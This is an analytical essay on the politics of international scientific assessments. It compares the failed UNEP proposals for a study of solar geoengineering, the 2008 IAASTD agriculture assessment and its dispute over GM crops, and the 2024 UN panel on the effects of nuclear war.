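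Aarti Gupta of Wageningen University doubted that any choice of forum would settle the dispute. She argued that no forum could be free of politics on such a question, and that people who disliked an assessment's conclusions would call the body that produced it political. She expected advocates of geoengineering to welcome an encouraging report from the UN and dismiss a sceptical one from the IPCC.

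### UNEP commissions its own report

UNEP then commissioned an expert report on SRM without a resolution and published it in 2023. This avoided the kind of negotiation in which Switzerland's proposal had failed. Governments did not have to agree on the experts' mandate line by line, so no delegation could narrow the mandate or delay the work by disputing the mandate's wording.

But the report lacked the broader legitimacy that a resolution would have given it, as McLaren and Corry point out. The member states had not jointly asked for it, so they had no particular obligation to take it up. The parties to the biodiversity treaty had ignored UNEP's Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s for partly similar reasons.

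When governments returned to the subject in 2024, most of those taking part still indicated that they did not know enough about SRM, especially its risks. Many wanted information about law, security and ethics as well as science, and they wanted a say in how experts collected it. The United States continued to argue that scientists had to do more work before governments discussed policy.

### 2024: three camps and one expert group

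Switzerland tried again at the session of 26 February to 1 March 2024, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19 February* (2024) describes as the largest yet, with 7,000 participants. Switzerland had taken the advice to leave out carbon removal, and its new draft proposed that UNEP convene an expert group on SRM alone. The group would report what is known about the science, the possible uses and control of the technology, its ethics, and its risks and benefits.

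The proposal lost support almost at once. Guinea, Monaco and Senegal had co-sponsored it, but Senegal, which had also backed the 2019 draft, withdrew and Guinea soon followed, as Biermann recounts in *African Countries Call for Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering in UN Environment Assembly*. Monaco was then Switzerland's only co-sponsor. The two withdrawals were an early sign that the main difficulty would no longer come only from the United States and Saudi Arabia.

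Many more developing countries joined the debate in 2024 than in 2019, and three camps formed. *A paradigm shift?*, by Biermann and Gupta, describes the camps' positions. Gupta helped start an academic campaign for an international agreement not to use SRM, so she is not a neutral observer, but McLaren and Corry describe the camps in much the same way.

| | African group | United States, with Saudi Arabia and Japan | European Union |
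|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | A repository of information sent in by governments and others | A resolution welcoming the work of the World Climate Research Programme | A broad assessment, with some government involvement |
| Relevant evidence | Risks only, including social, legal and security risks | Natural science, covering benefits as well as risks | A wide range of expertise |
| Preamble | A reference to African ministers' call for non-use | Little or no language on precaution or future rules | An explicit reference to the precautionary principle |

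The African group's position dated from August 2023, when the continent's environment ministers called for a global mechanism to ensure that nobody used SRM. Djibouti led the group's negotiations in Nairobi. African governments wanted better access to information, but they feared that an official assessment would legitimize unrestricted research, which would lead to experiments and then to use. A repository seemed safer because UNEP would only share existing information, without judging whether SRM might be worthwhile.

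Distrust of the study's likely authors added to this fear. African and Latin American delegates complained repeatedly that northern researchers dominated the field. Several poor and vulnerable countries were among the strongest critics of SRM research, although its supporters often say that it is needed for the sake of such countries. Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu supported the African position. One delegate from a developing country objected to the phrase "potential risks" and insisted that the text call the risks "unacceptable".

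The United States called its position "science first". It held that discussing rules, or even collecting governments' opinions, before scientists had reported would prejudge SRM. It also resisted any assessment of social, legal or security risks, and Russia supported it in deleting text on access to geopolitical and security assessments. Other delegations replied that a purely scientific study would also prejudge SRM, because it assumed that SRM would be acceptable if climate science favoured it.

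McLaren and Corry suspect that the United States mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action. One delegate told them that the United States believed it had a technological lead, which it might keep by limiting what governments shared. That is only one delegate's impression, and it seems inconsistent with the Biden administration's evident lack of enthusiasm for SRM. The administration had prioritized domestic emissions cuts and had published a report on SRM research only under pressure from Congress. But a government may not want others to make rules about a technology even if it has no plan to use it.

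The European Union wanted to go further than Switzerland. The European Commission and Belgium, which then held the EU presidency, proposed long amendments to add precaution, wider expertise and possibly a role for governments in overseeing the work. The EU later acted as a mediator, but McLaren and Corry think it misjudged this role, because it looked for compromises that the United States might accept and gave too little weight to the African group, which by then was just as able to block agreement.

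Norway sided with the EU, while Australia, Britain and Canada took positions between those of the EU and the United States. China, India and Russia did not clearly belong to any camp, though India was more favourable to the original Swiss plan than the United States was.

### Too strong for one side and too weak for the other

Switzerland revised its draft repeatedly over ten days. The assessment by an expert group was dropped, and the talks turned to the repository that many developing countries had said they wanted. Near the end, the co-chairs of the negotiating group proposed a compromise. UNEP would have written a paper on options for a repository, to be set up with the WMO, and governments would have decided later on any further steps.

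Neither side would accept even that draft. The United States objected to collecting submissions from governments and interest groups before "neutral scientific information" was available. The African group rejected a role for the WMO, whose research programme the United States had been promoting, and disliked wording that might legitimise new SRM activities. The African group, Mexico, Pakistan and the Pacific islands also thought the preamble said too little about precaution and concern over SRM, while the United States thought it said too much. Time ran out, and Switzerland withdrew the draft.

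A compromise usually succeeds when each side prefers it to no agreement, but here both sides could do quite well without one. The United States would keep its freedom of action, and the research programme it favoured would continue. The African group would keep its ministers' call for non-use and the 2010 decision under the biodiversity treaty. A new resolution weaker than these might have undermined them, so African governments had reason to prefer no resolution. When the sponsors cut the draft to satisfy one side, they also removed what the other might have valued.

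Brazil's proposal for money to help developing countries build their own research capacity met similar trouble. Several of these countries supported it, and it could have answered the complaint about northern dominance. But the United States and the African group both came to oppose it, for different reasons.

The habit of deciding by consensus doesn't fully explain the outcome. CEOBS's *UNEA-6 passes resolution on environmental assistance and recovery* reports that the same session adopted a resolution from Ukraine on environmental damage in armed conflict, with agreement even between states at war. Governments can agree on a bitterly disputed subject if none of them would rather have no text, but on SRM at least two sides preferred no text to the one on offer.

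McLaren and Corry think a deal might have been possible if the draft had acknowledged the African call for non-use, admitted a wider range of evidence and placed research under precautionary rules. That could have won over the African group, but the United States and Saudi Arabia would have had to accept nearly everything they had opposed. A vote would have been a more plausible way to adopt such a text. It might well have produced a repository on African terms, but probably not the Swiss expert group, which many of the same governments did not want.

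### Changing the preferred forum

In 2019 the United States insisted that governments wait for the IPCC. The panel's sixth assessment, published in 2021 and 2022, included material on SRM, which should have removed the objection that a study was premature. In 2024 the United States instead named the World Climate Research Programme, part of the WMO's work, which had recently announced a project on "climate intervention". Few details of the project existed. Many delegations saw the programme as a narrow network of climate scientists, and some were alarmed that a leading SRM researcher was one of the project's two chairs.

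This looks like forum shifting, since the United States kept objecting after the event that was supposed to resolve its objection. A more charitable reading is that both forums were scientific bodies focused on climate, so the United States was at least consistent about the kind of institution it trusted. It also held this position under two presidents with very different climate policies, which suggests a lasting American interest in keeping the subject away from bodies that could go on to make rules. The United States has since decided to leave the IPCC, the forum it had insisted on in 2019.

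The other side also had reasons to care about the forum. Many developing countries value UNEP because it takes a broad view of environment and development and provides information to states that have few experts of their own. Gupta and Biermann suggest taking SRM to the UN General Assembly, where the Global South has a firm majority of votes. They argue that control of the climate by a few powerful states would be much more than an environmental problem. But they are also forum shifting, because they recommend the General Assembly partly in the expectation of a better result there.

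Governments disagreed about which body should run the study largely because the choice would shape its mandate. A panel of climate scientists would mostly have estimated how SRM affects temperature and rainfall, while UNEP could also have studied ecosystems, law and the interests of people who might be harmed.

### No new proposal in 2025

In July 2025 African environment ministers reaffirmed their position and asked their governments to promote non-use in all other relevant negotiations. Gupta's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, reports that close to sixty countries in the Global South have now spoken out against SRM. A new proposal for an expert group would therefore face larger and better prepared opposition than Switzerland's did in 2024.

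No government submitted a draft resolution on SRM to the next session of the Environment Assembly, in December 2025. Governments adopted only 11 of 15 draft resolutions at that session, according to Down To Earth's *UNEA-7 talks end with 11 resolutions and lingering divisions* (2025), and the American delegation formally dissociated itself during the proceedings. For the first time, governments also failed to adopt the summary for policymakers of the Global Environment Outlook, UNEP's main report on the state of the environment. Governments that could not agree on the summary of a long-established assessment were unlikely to agree to start a new one on SRM.

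People at the session still discussed SRM in corridors and at side events. Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, describe conversations with campaigners, young people, officials and scientists, many of them African. Some wanted a ban and others wanted stronger governance, but many opposed using SRM and still wanted to learn about it. One told them, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." Hassan and Thompson's organisation works on how societies should deliberate about SRM, so it may have attracted people who were already willing to talk.

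This fits what the African group asked for in 2024, when it rejected an expert group but wanted a repository. African governments firmly oppose using SRM, but they don't oppose learning more about it. A future sponsor might therefore do better to agree the terms of a study with them before submitting a draft, though the United States could still object to those terms.

Meanwhile, funded research on SRM continues in the United States and Britain, and on a smaller scale in some developing countries. Companies such as Stardust Solutions, an Israeli start-up, hope to commercialise it. The Environment Assembly meets every two years, so Switzerland or another sponsor should have its next regular opportunity to propose a study in 2027.

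## The world agriculture assessment of 2008 and the dispute over genetically modified crops

Unlike the two Swiss proposals on SRM, the proposed world assessment of agriculture went ahead, although it covered an equally divisive technology, genetically modified crops. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) ran from 2004 to 2008, and governments, companies and campaign groups shared its governing board. Fifty-eight governments approved its results, but two large biotechnology companies had already withdrawn, and Australia, Canada and the United States withheld their full approval.

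### From modified crops to the whole of agriculture

The assessment grew out of talks that the World Bank held with companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) about how well scientists understood biotechnology, especially transgenic crops, which carry genes from other organisms. According to IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), these talks led the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to ask in August 2002 whether the world needed an international assessment. The two organisations held eleven consultations with more than 800 people in 2003, and governments endorsed the plan in Nairobi in September 2004. The UN Environment Programme, the UN Development Programme, UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, joined the World Bank and FAO as sponsors.

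Robert Watson, the World Bank's chief scientist and the chair of the IPCC until 2002, started the consultations and then directed the assessment.

By 2004 the assessment's scope had grown far beyond modified crops. It was to cover every kind of agricultural knowledge, including farmers' own, and how that knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty, improve health and rural livelihoods, and make development fairer and more sustainable. Biotechnology became one of eight themes in the final synthesis, alongside others such as trade and the role of women in farming.

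*The politics of global assessments* (Scoones, 2009), a study based on about 30 interviews with participants, argues that this breadth sometimes helped them get past whether modified crops were good or bad and ask which technologies suited which farmers. But the breadth also brought in arguments about patents and corporate control, which a review of crop science would probably have left out.

At first both sides expected the assessment to favour genetically modified crops. An industry-funded website predicted a scientific assessment of biotech crops, and Scoones reads this as a hope that it would prove them useful. Many NGOs feared that the organisers wanted them involved only to make an endorsement of the crops look fair. La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, stayed out to avoid being co-opted.

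### Sixty seats on one bureau

The organisers combined features of two earlier assessments. As in the IPCC, governments met in plenary to settle the scope, budget and timetable, and at the end they had to approve the summaries line by line. The bureau included people from outside government, as in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which Watson had also led. The Kenyan geologist Judi Wakhungu and the Swiss entomologist Hans Herren co-chaired the bureau.

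| Group | Seats | Some of the members |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 30 | Nine from North America and Europe, 21 from other regions |
| International institutions | 8 | CGIAR (a network of agricultural research centres), the World Conservation Union |
| Companies | 6 | Syngenta, Unilever |
| Producers' groups | 6 | International Federation of Agricultural Producers |
| NGOs | 6 | Greenpeace International, Pesticide Action Network |
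| Consumer groups | 4 | Consumers International |

Governments elected the members for their half of the bureau, while companies, NGOs, producers and consumers each chose their own, according to *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD* (Labbouz and Treyer, 2010). Companies had as many seats as NGOs, but only a tenth of the total.

The bureau selected about 400 authors from nominations, who served in a personal capacity. Each chapter needed equal numbers of male and female authors, and one of its two lead authors had to come from a developing country. Anyone could comment on the drafts online during two rounds of review. Governments and the sponsors paid most of the cost, which Labbouz and Treyer put at about $12 million and Scoones at more than $15 million.

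Opponents sat on the same bureau, but one co-chair told Scoones that nobody trusted anyone else and that one participant kept walking out.

The first major dispute was over computer models. Watson wanted scenarios of farming up to 2050, and Australia funded the work. Modellers from the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington dominated the group that produced them. NGOs and many African authors objected that the models' assumptions excluded other ways of farming, and that few people outside the group had the expertise to challenge them. The bureau eventually replaced the planned scenarios chapter with simpler projections. That chapter might have given the authors a structured way to compare futures with and without widespread use of modified crops.

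### What the reports concluded

The IAASTD neither endorsed genetically modified crops nor called for a ban. Its synthesis report said that views differed widely on the risks and benefits for health, the environment and the economy, that many of the risks were still unknown, and that some of the information was "anecdotal and contradictory". The executive summary proposed that biotechnology research follow local priorities, set through an open process in which the public could question the technology's social and legal effects as well as its technical ones.

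The summary for sub-Saharan Africa was more cautious. It warned that modified crops could contaminate the seed farmers save, and it referred to "evidence of negative health impacts", a stronger claim than the synthesis report's statements of uncertainty.

Much of the dispute was about how to judge a young technology. Because of its goals, the assessment focused on what modified crops had already done for the poor, and Scoones describes the field evidence on this as weak and limited. The companies put more weight on what the crops could do in future if regulators allowed it. An author could accept every yield trial the companies cited and still doubt that the crops had reduced poverty. But a test based on past results tends to count against a new technology, however promising it is.

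### Monsanto and Syngenta leave

Before the final meeting, Syngenta's representative left the bureau and Monsanto stopped funding the assessment. The Bioscience Resource Project's *How the science media failed the IAASTD* (2008) dates these withdrawals to October 2007, and Scoones also puts them in late 2007. A press report reproduced in Global Agriculture's *Scientists sound-off on the IAASTD process* places them in 2008, perhaps because the news became widely known then.

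CropLife International, the industry's federation, explained that its members could not get their views into the drafts. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist who had taken part, gave a fuller account in *New Scientist*. She wrote that the assessment showed "blatant disregard for the benefits of existing technologies", that it made claims the evidence did not support, and that social science had replaced scientific analysis.

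*The row over the IAASTD report*, published by GMWatch, a website that campaigns against modified crops, includes a reply from Angelika Hilbeck, who helped write the text on biotechnology. Hilbeck says the industry had more than three years to supply any missing facts. She could not recall a single discussion with Keith and says Keith never delivered the promised drafts, which contradicts Keith's claim of "active participation". Hilbeck was defending her own work, but Scoones also reports that some writing teams complained of months of foot-dragging before the companies left.

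The Bioscience Resource Project suspected that the companies had withdrawn strategically, arguing that participants often abandon negotiations in public when they think they can gain more by discrediting the result than by staying. The withdrawal did discredit the assessment in some press coverage, but this does not prove that the companies intended it, since they might also have left because they were losing the argument. The same commentary contrasts "a tiny handful" of corporate biotechnologists with 4,000 independent scientists, although IAASTD itself counts only 400 authors.

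Under the bureau's rules, the companies could not stop the work by leaving. Their absence mattered more for the report's reputation. Watson admitted that as director he "didn't succeed" in keeping everyone involved.

### Johannesburg, April 2008

Governments met in Johannesburg from 7 to 11 April 2008 to accept the full reports and approve the summaries. All those present welcomed the work in a joint statement. IAASTD's published lists show 58 governments that approved the global summary and three that did not fully approve it: Australia, Canada and the United States. Scoones counts 57 approvals and adds that Britain signed up "in the end", citing a ministerial statement from June 2008. Most likely, 57 governments approved the text in Johannesburg and Britain followed two months later.

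Scoones also reports that 110 countries took part in the assessment, so nearly half of them are missing from both lists. Argentina, Germany, Japan and South Africa are on neither list.

The three dissenters could not stop the others from adopting the text. Their objections went into an annex, and the summary kept passages that the United States disliked. The American delegation still influenced the wording somewhat by fighting in the plenary to water down the conclusions. According to a story that Scoones thinks may be apocryphal, the US government had a thousand officials searching the drafts for words to dispute.

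Australia, Canada and the United States all called the reports a useful or valuable contribution, and none mentioned biotechnology in its general statement. In IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, Australia said it "cannot agree with all assertions and options". Canada found passages that needed "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis", and in IAASTD's *Reservations on Synthesis Report* it referred more sharply to "numerous areas of concern". The United States had "specific and substantive concerns" about every report and would not give an "unqualified endorsement".

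In notes on individual passages, the United States objected that two key findings of the global summary lacked balance on new technologies, "including modern biotechnology". It also wanted different wording on patents and on opening agricultural markets to foreign competition. The United States and Canada both asked for a sentence about helping poor countries benefit from freer trade. China agreed with the United States that an entire section of the executive summary was not balanced or comprehensive, but approved the summary anyway.

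Many in the NGOs believed that the three governments withheld full approval because they supported modified crops. That was probably part of the reason, but the notes suggest that trade mattered too. Brazil, China and India approved the summary although their farmers grew modified crops, so support for the technology did not determine how a government acted.

### Whose knowledge should count

The executive of the CGIAR centres, which had a seat on the bureau, also complained that the draft minimised the "actual and potential benefits" of biotechnology and treated trade liberalisation unfairly. This criticism deserves more weight than the companies', because the centres do research for developing countries and do not depend on selling seed. But the centres were not neutral, since their network included some prominent supporters of modified crops.

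Keith also complained that the authors had not examined organic farming as critically as biotechnology. Others blamed the way the organisers chose the authors. Carl Pray, an American economist, called the rules on the make-up of author teams "excruciatingly politically correct in some ways", and Rodney Brown, a former US agriculture official, said that "not all input is equally valuable". The political scientist Robert Paarlberg thought the assessment was much less scientifically credible than the IPCC's work.

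Campaigners worked hard to influence the text. Pesticide Action Network's North American branch urged sympathisers to become authors and gave reviewers a guide to the draft chapters. Greenpeace asked farmers and NGOs for success stories about sustainable agriculture that could serve as evidence. The rules allowed all this, and the US government also put a lot of effort into the review. Still, an open review gives the most influence to the groups that can organise the most reviewers, and those groups may not know the most about the subject.

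Labbouz and Treyer suggest judging the assessment as an advocacy strategy. It failed to produce a consensus, but in their view it strengthened the case for small-scale and ecological farming. Success as advocacy would be awkward for IAASTD, which claimed to offer options without advocating particular policies.

Defenders of the assessment replied that plant science alone could not answer the questions governments had asked. A trial can show that a crop yields more, but not whether a poor farmer can afford the seed or get the harvest to market. They also denied that the process was unfair to industry. Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD* points out that the companies had helped select the lead scientists whose findings they later rejected. On this view, six seats entitled companies to be heard but not to veto findings.

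The defenders have a strong case on the veto, since a company that sells a product should not decide what an assessment concludes about it. Their claim that representation was fair is weaker. Participants told Scoones that working farmers and their organisations had hardly any voice, even though producers' groups had seats. NGOs often spoke for farmers, with no formal mandate and with firm positions of their own on modified crops.

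Scoones thinks the organisers' main mistake was expecting experts to resolve such disputes by discussing the evidence. The organisers had no procedure for setting out disagreements over values, so the authors argued about them in private and settled on vague wording. Labbouz and Treyer likewise recommend making disagreements explicit. On modified crops, the authors could have printed the competing readings of the evidence side by side, with the assumptions behind each. The companies might still have left, but would have found it harder to complain that the report ignored their view.

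### After the assessment

The reports appeared during a food crisis and attracted interest. Watson discussed the rise in food prices as the assessment's director in *Testimony to the Financial Services Committee of the US House of Representatives*, despite the US government's reservations. According to Labbouz and Treyer, experts at an FAO forum on feeding the world in 2050 discussed the findings in October 2009, and Herren presented them to a global conference on agricultural research in March 2010. The European Environment Agency later cited the assessment in one of its own reports.

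These modest signs of influence do not show that any government changed its research budget or its rules on modified crops because of the assessment. Labbouz and Treyer left its long-term effect for others to judge. *Food Fight*, an academic article on what went wrong, treats the assessment as a failure that key governments "repudiated". That word is too strong for three governments that called the reports useful, one of which, Canada, also asked that other governments consider them.

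The sponsors did not turn the assessment into a permanent body. The nearest thing to a successor is the High Level Panel of Experts on Food Security and Nutrition, which advises the UN's Committee on World Food Security. But governments set up the panel as part of a reform of that committee after the 2008 food crisis, not to continue IAASTD's work.

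## The effects of nuclear war: a panel created over the votes of nuclear-armed states

In October 2024 Ireland and New Zealand asked the UN General Assembly to create a panel of 21 scientists to assess what a nuclear war would do to people, societies and the planet. France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it. Ireland and New Zealand put their draft to a vote and won easily, whereas Switzerland had withdrawn its drafts on SRM when it could not get agreement. The panel began work in 2025 and must report in 2027.

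### Why the sponsors wanted a new study

The UN had studied the effects of nuclear war in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The General Assembly requested the last of these studies in 1985, and the UN published it in 1989. It confirmed that all countries, even those far from the explosions, would be in extreme danger from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail in the cold.

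Ireland's ambassador, Fergal Mythen, explained why this was out of date in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on behalf of Ireland and New Zealand introducing draft resolution*. Climate and data modelling had improved greatly since 1989, and societies and economies had become much more interdependent. Researchers had studied separate aspects of nuclear war, but no current report open to all governments and the public covered the effects together. The science academies of the G7 countries had also called for more work.

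The idea came from scientists who advise the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so they could easily have dismissed a study tied to it. The sponsors called their draft "treaty-agnostic" and presented the panel as a one-time effort. After consulting other governments, they also limited the mandate to the physical effects and societal consequences of a nuclear war, which excluded questions such as whether nuclear deterrence works.

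### The mandate

UN General Assembly resolution 79/238, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), sets the panel's terms of reference. They cover effects at every scale from local to planetary, in the days, weeks and decades after a nuclear war. The subjects include climate, radiation, public health, agriculture, ecosystems and the world economy. The panel reviews existing studies and can commission new ones, including computer models. It must publish a comprehensive report with key conclusions and areas for further research, but is not required to make policy recommendations.

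Members serve as volunteers in a personal capacity. The resolution required the Secretary-General to choose them through a public call, and encouraged governments, scientific institutions and individual experts to nominate candidates. He had to select for scientific expertise while ensuring impartiality and a fair balance of regions and of men and women, drawing on advice from UN agencies. The panel must meet online at least once a quarter, and its chair briefs the Assembly at the 2025 and 2026 sessions. The Assembly will consider the final report at the session that opens in 2027.

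Governments do not have to approve the report or a summary of it, so the panel's opponents cannot contest the text line by line as they could in the IPCC.

### The votes

The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, adopted the draft on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions. The nine nuclear-armed states were split between voting for, voting against and abstaining.

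| State | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | No |
| Russia | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| India | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | Did not vote |

Nine fewer states took part in the second vote, on Christmas Eve, so the drop from 144 to 136 probably reflects absences more than changes of position.

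France, Russia and the United Kingdom can each veto Security Council resolutions, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly's First Committee also decides by majority, unlike other multilateral disarmament meetings, which work by consensus (Kuramitsu, 2024, *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*). If it had required consensus, any one of the three states could have stopped the panel.

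The opponents could not have blocked the draft by arguing for a two-thirds majority either. In the Assembly, 139 states voted yes or no, so a simple majority was 70 votes and a two-thirds majority was 93. The draft received 136. Even if all 57 states that did not vote yes had voted no, it would have had 70.5 percent of the 193 votes.

Britain seems to have sought more votes against the resolution. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Stop hobbling UN research on nuclear war impacts, scientists tell UK government* (2024) cites unnamed UN sources who said British officials were urging other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, to vote no. Reaching Critical Will reports similar claims about France. Both organisations campaigned for the resolution, and neither provides documents to support the claims. If the lobbying took place, it won no votes against the panel. Nine NATO members,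 including Germany, Italy and Canada, voted yes and twenty abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Abstaining let these governments avoid openly opposing Britain and France without blocking the panel.

### The British case against the panel

David Riley, Britain's ambassador for disarmament, explained his government's vote in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He argued that governments have long known what the effects would be. The preamble to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 refers to the devastation a nuclear war would cause, and a special session of the Assembly on disarmament repeated the point in 1978. Riley said that Britain supports research that preserves this knowledge for future generations, but that plenty of research already exists. He thought a panel could not produce "new" evidence or bring a world without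 nuclear weapons any closer, and he called its objectives "ill-defined and ambiguous". He also hoped that voluntary contributions would cover the costs, in a year when UN money was short.

France likewise argued that the panel would add nothing to what governments already understood. The United States was sceptical that the findings would help, but said it was "not opposed in principle to a discussion" and would consider taking part. It insisted that the work be unbiased and based on evidence. Russia's reasons are less clear. Diaz-Maurin (2024) reported in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* that Russia had given no official explanation, but he wrote the same of Britain and France, which did explain their votes.

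Riley is right that no government needs a panel to learn that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but the size of the catastrophe and its spread to countries outside the war are still very uncertain. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that climate effects and social breakdown could together destroy world agriculture and kill about ten times as many. Deaths from environmental change are much harder to predict than deaths from blast and burns, which scientists can calculate fairly easily.

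American experts had found similar gaps. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the Defense Department's models of nuclear war focus on immediate effects and military objectives, and so cover only some of the consequences. They called for a better understanding of fires, damage to modern cities, climatic effects, and psychological, social and political consequences. In 2020 Congress had ordered a separate study of the environmental effects, which the Academies published in 2025. Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist who campaigned for the UN panel, told Diaz-Maurin that this study left out radioactive fallout.

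Riley's doubts about disarmament are harder to dismiss. In *The Security of All Peoples*, Betre, Mian and Patton (2026) concede that science cannot produce consensus where politics has failed to, but argue that it can still give governments a common starting point. They argue that this matters because a few states decide whether to fight a nuclear war, while many others would suffer from it. The sponsors also expected the study to strengthen the taboo against nuclear weapons. These benefits are more modest than disarmament, and they don't require any nuclear-armed state to change its policy.

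The complaint about unclear objectives also has some merit. The final mandate is specific about its subjects, but 21 volunteers have to cover everything from radiation sickness to the collapse of trade, over periods from days to decades.

### Deterrence and reputation

Some supporters of the panel suspect that its opponents had a reason they did not give. At a 2023 meeting on the National Academies' environmental study, Christopher Yeaw, of a research centre sponsored by US Strategic Command, warned that deterrence would weaken if Russia and China believed that concern about environmental damage would stop the United States from ever using nuclear weapons. The climate scientist Alan Robock told Diaz-Maurin that this reasoning gives the American nuclear establishment an interest in playing down the effects of nuclear war.

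Yeaw's point is coherent, since a threat deters only if the other side thinks it might be carried out. But he was speaking about American policy and a different study, and the United States only abstained, so his testimony is weak evidence of why Britain, France and Russia voted no.

The nuclear-armed states also had reason to expect campaigners to use the report against them. Robock said it would speed up adoption of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Reaching Critical Will hoped it would expose deterrence as a dangerous gamble.

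China relies on nuclear weapons too, yet it voted for the panel. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the vote let China present itself as more responsible than other nuclear powers. It might also ease the pressure on China to explain its growing arsenal and join arms control talks. On this reading, China expected to gain more from supporting the study than it could lose from the panel's findings.

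### The 21 members

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the panel on 17 July 2025. The members, listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, include specialists in radiation, the atmosphere, animal nutrition, public health and supply chains. The chair is Ana María Cetto Kramis, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

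Some scientists from the states that opposed the panel still joined it. Andrew Haines, a British public health researcher, is a member although his government voted no. Georgiy Stenchikov, another member, studied the climatic effects of nuclear war at the Soviet Academy of Sciences and later worked in the United States and Saudi Arabia. But no member worked for a French or Russian university or government laboratory when appointed.

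Two members come from weapons laboratories. Manvendra Dubey is an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos in the United States, and Zhao Wuwen directs a strategic studies centre at the China Academy of Engineering Physics. According to the UN disarmament office's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war*, Dubey has studied how wildfire smoke cools the climate, work that helps test the nuclear winter hypothesis. Their membership makes it harder to portray the panel as a group of campaigners.

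Other members have links to the disarmament movement. Sébastien Philippe belongs to the scientific group that first recommended the study. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, is a vice-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. He has spent decades researching radiation-induced leukaemia and has treated survivors. The panel chose him as a deputy chair at its first meeting. But he told reporters afterwards that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. He also said that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless states abandoned deterrence.

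These remarks make it easy for opponents to call the panel biased, though they don't show that it is. Tomonaga announced a conclusion before the work had begun, on a question where estimates differ enormously, and took a policy position outside the panel's mandate. The United States had made clear in 2024 that it would judge the panel by its impartiality.

### Meetings and money

The panel held its first meeting over two days in 2025 and set up seven working groups. Cetto briefed the First Committee that October. In December the panel began consulting civil society groups. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, presented research on how the use of nuclear weapons could damage the global economy and financial system. In April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners at UN headquarters during the NPT review conference. Human Rights Now's *Report on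 the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) says participants asked for regular contact with outside experts and for the inclusion of affected communities and younger researchers. The UN scheduled further sessions in Geneva for September.

At another event in April, Cetto said the report would appear in 2027, according to *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. In early November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel as still updating the scientific assessment. The panel had published no draft findings by then.

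The panel does this work with very little money. The United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39* (2024) estimates the cost to the regular UN budget.

| Item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in six languages | – | $43,200 | $115,100 |
| Video links | $46,000 | $46,000 | – |
| Chair's travel | $9,500 | $9,500 | – |
| Webcasts | $5,900 | $5,900 | – |
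| Staff assessment (an internal UN levy on salaries) | – | $5,200 | $13,800 |
| Total | $61,400 | $109,800 | $128,900 |

The panel's estimated cost is about $300,000 over three years, more than half of it for documents. The world agriculture assessment cost at least forty times as much. The estimate includes nothing for research or modelling, although the resolution directs the panel to commission studies, so the panel will need voluntary contributions or unpaid scientists. Riley, who wanted even the panel's basic costs met by donations, predicted that it could not produce new evidence, and the lack of research money makes that outcome more likely.

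The UN's wider shortage of money adds to the panel's difficulties. *The perfect UN financing storm* (Hendra, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the United States had paused most of its compulsory payments to the UN and all of its voluntary ones. The panel's small budget offers some protection, since cutting it would save the UN almost nothing, and the shortage has not visibly stopped the panel's meetings. The greater danger is that the panel finishes on time with a thinner report. Shortages have already affected the UN's much older committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which told the Assembly in 2024 that three scientific evaluations planned to begin between 2020 and 2024 had not started, largely for lack of resources. The committee also called voluntary funding unpredictable and unsustainable.

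### What opponents can still withhold

A government that lost the vote can still refuse to share information. The resolution only "encourages" states to provide data and analyses, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly committed to giving the panel access to its files. Dubey and Zhao serve in a personal capacity, which does not entitle them to share their laboratories' secrets.

Secrecy would hurt some parts of the assessment more than others. To estimate deaths from famine, scientists have to work out, in turn, which targets would be hit, how much there would burn, how much smoke would rise and stay in the air, how the climate would respond and how crops would fare. Governments keep their target plans secret, but civilian scientists can study most of the later steps with public data. If the National Academies are right about the Defense Department's models, the American military may not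 know much more than outsiders about the long-term effects.

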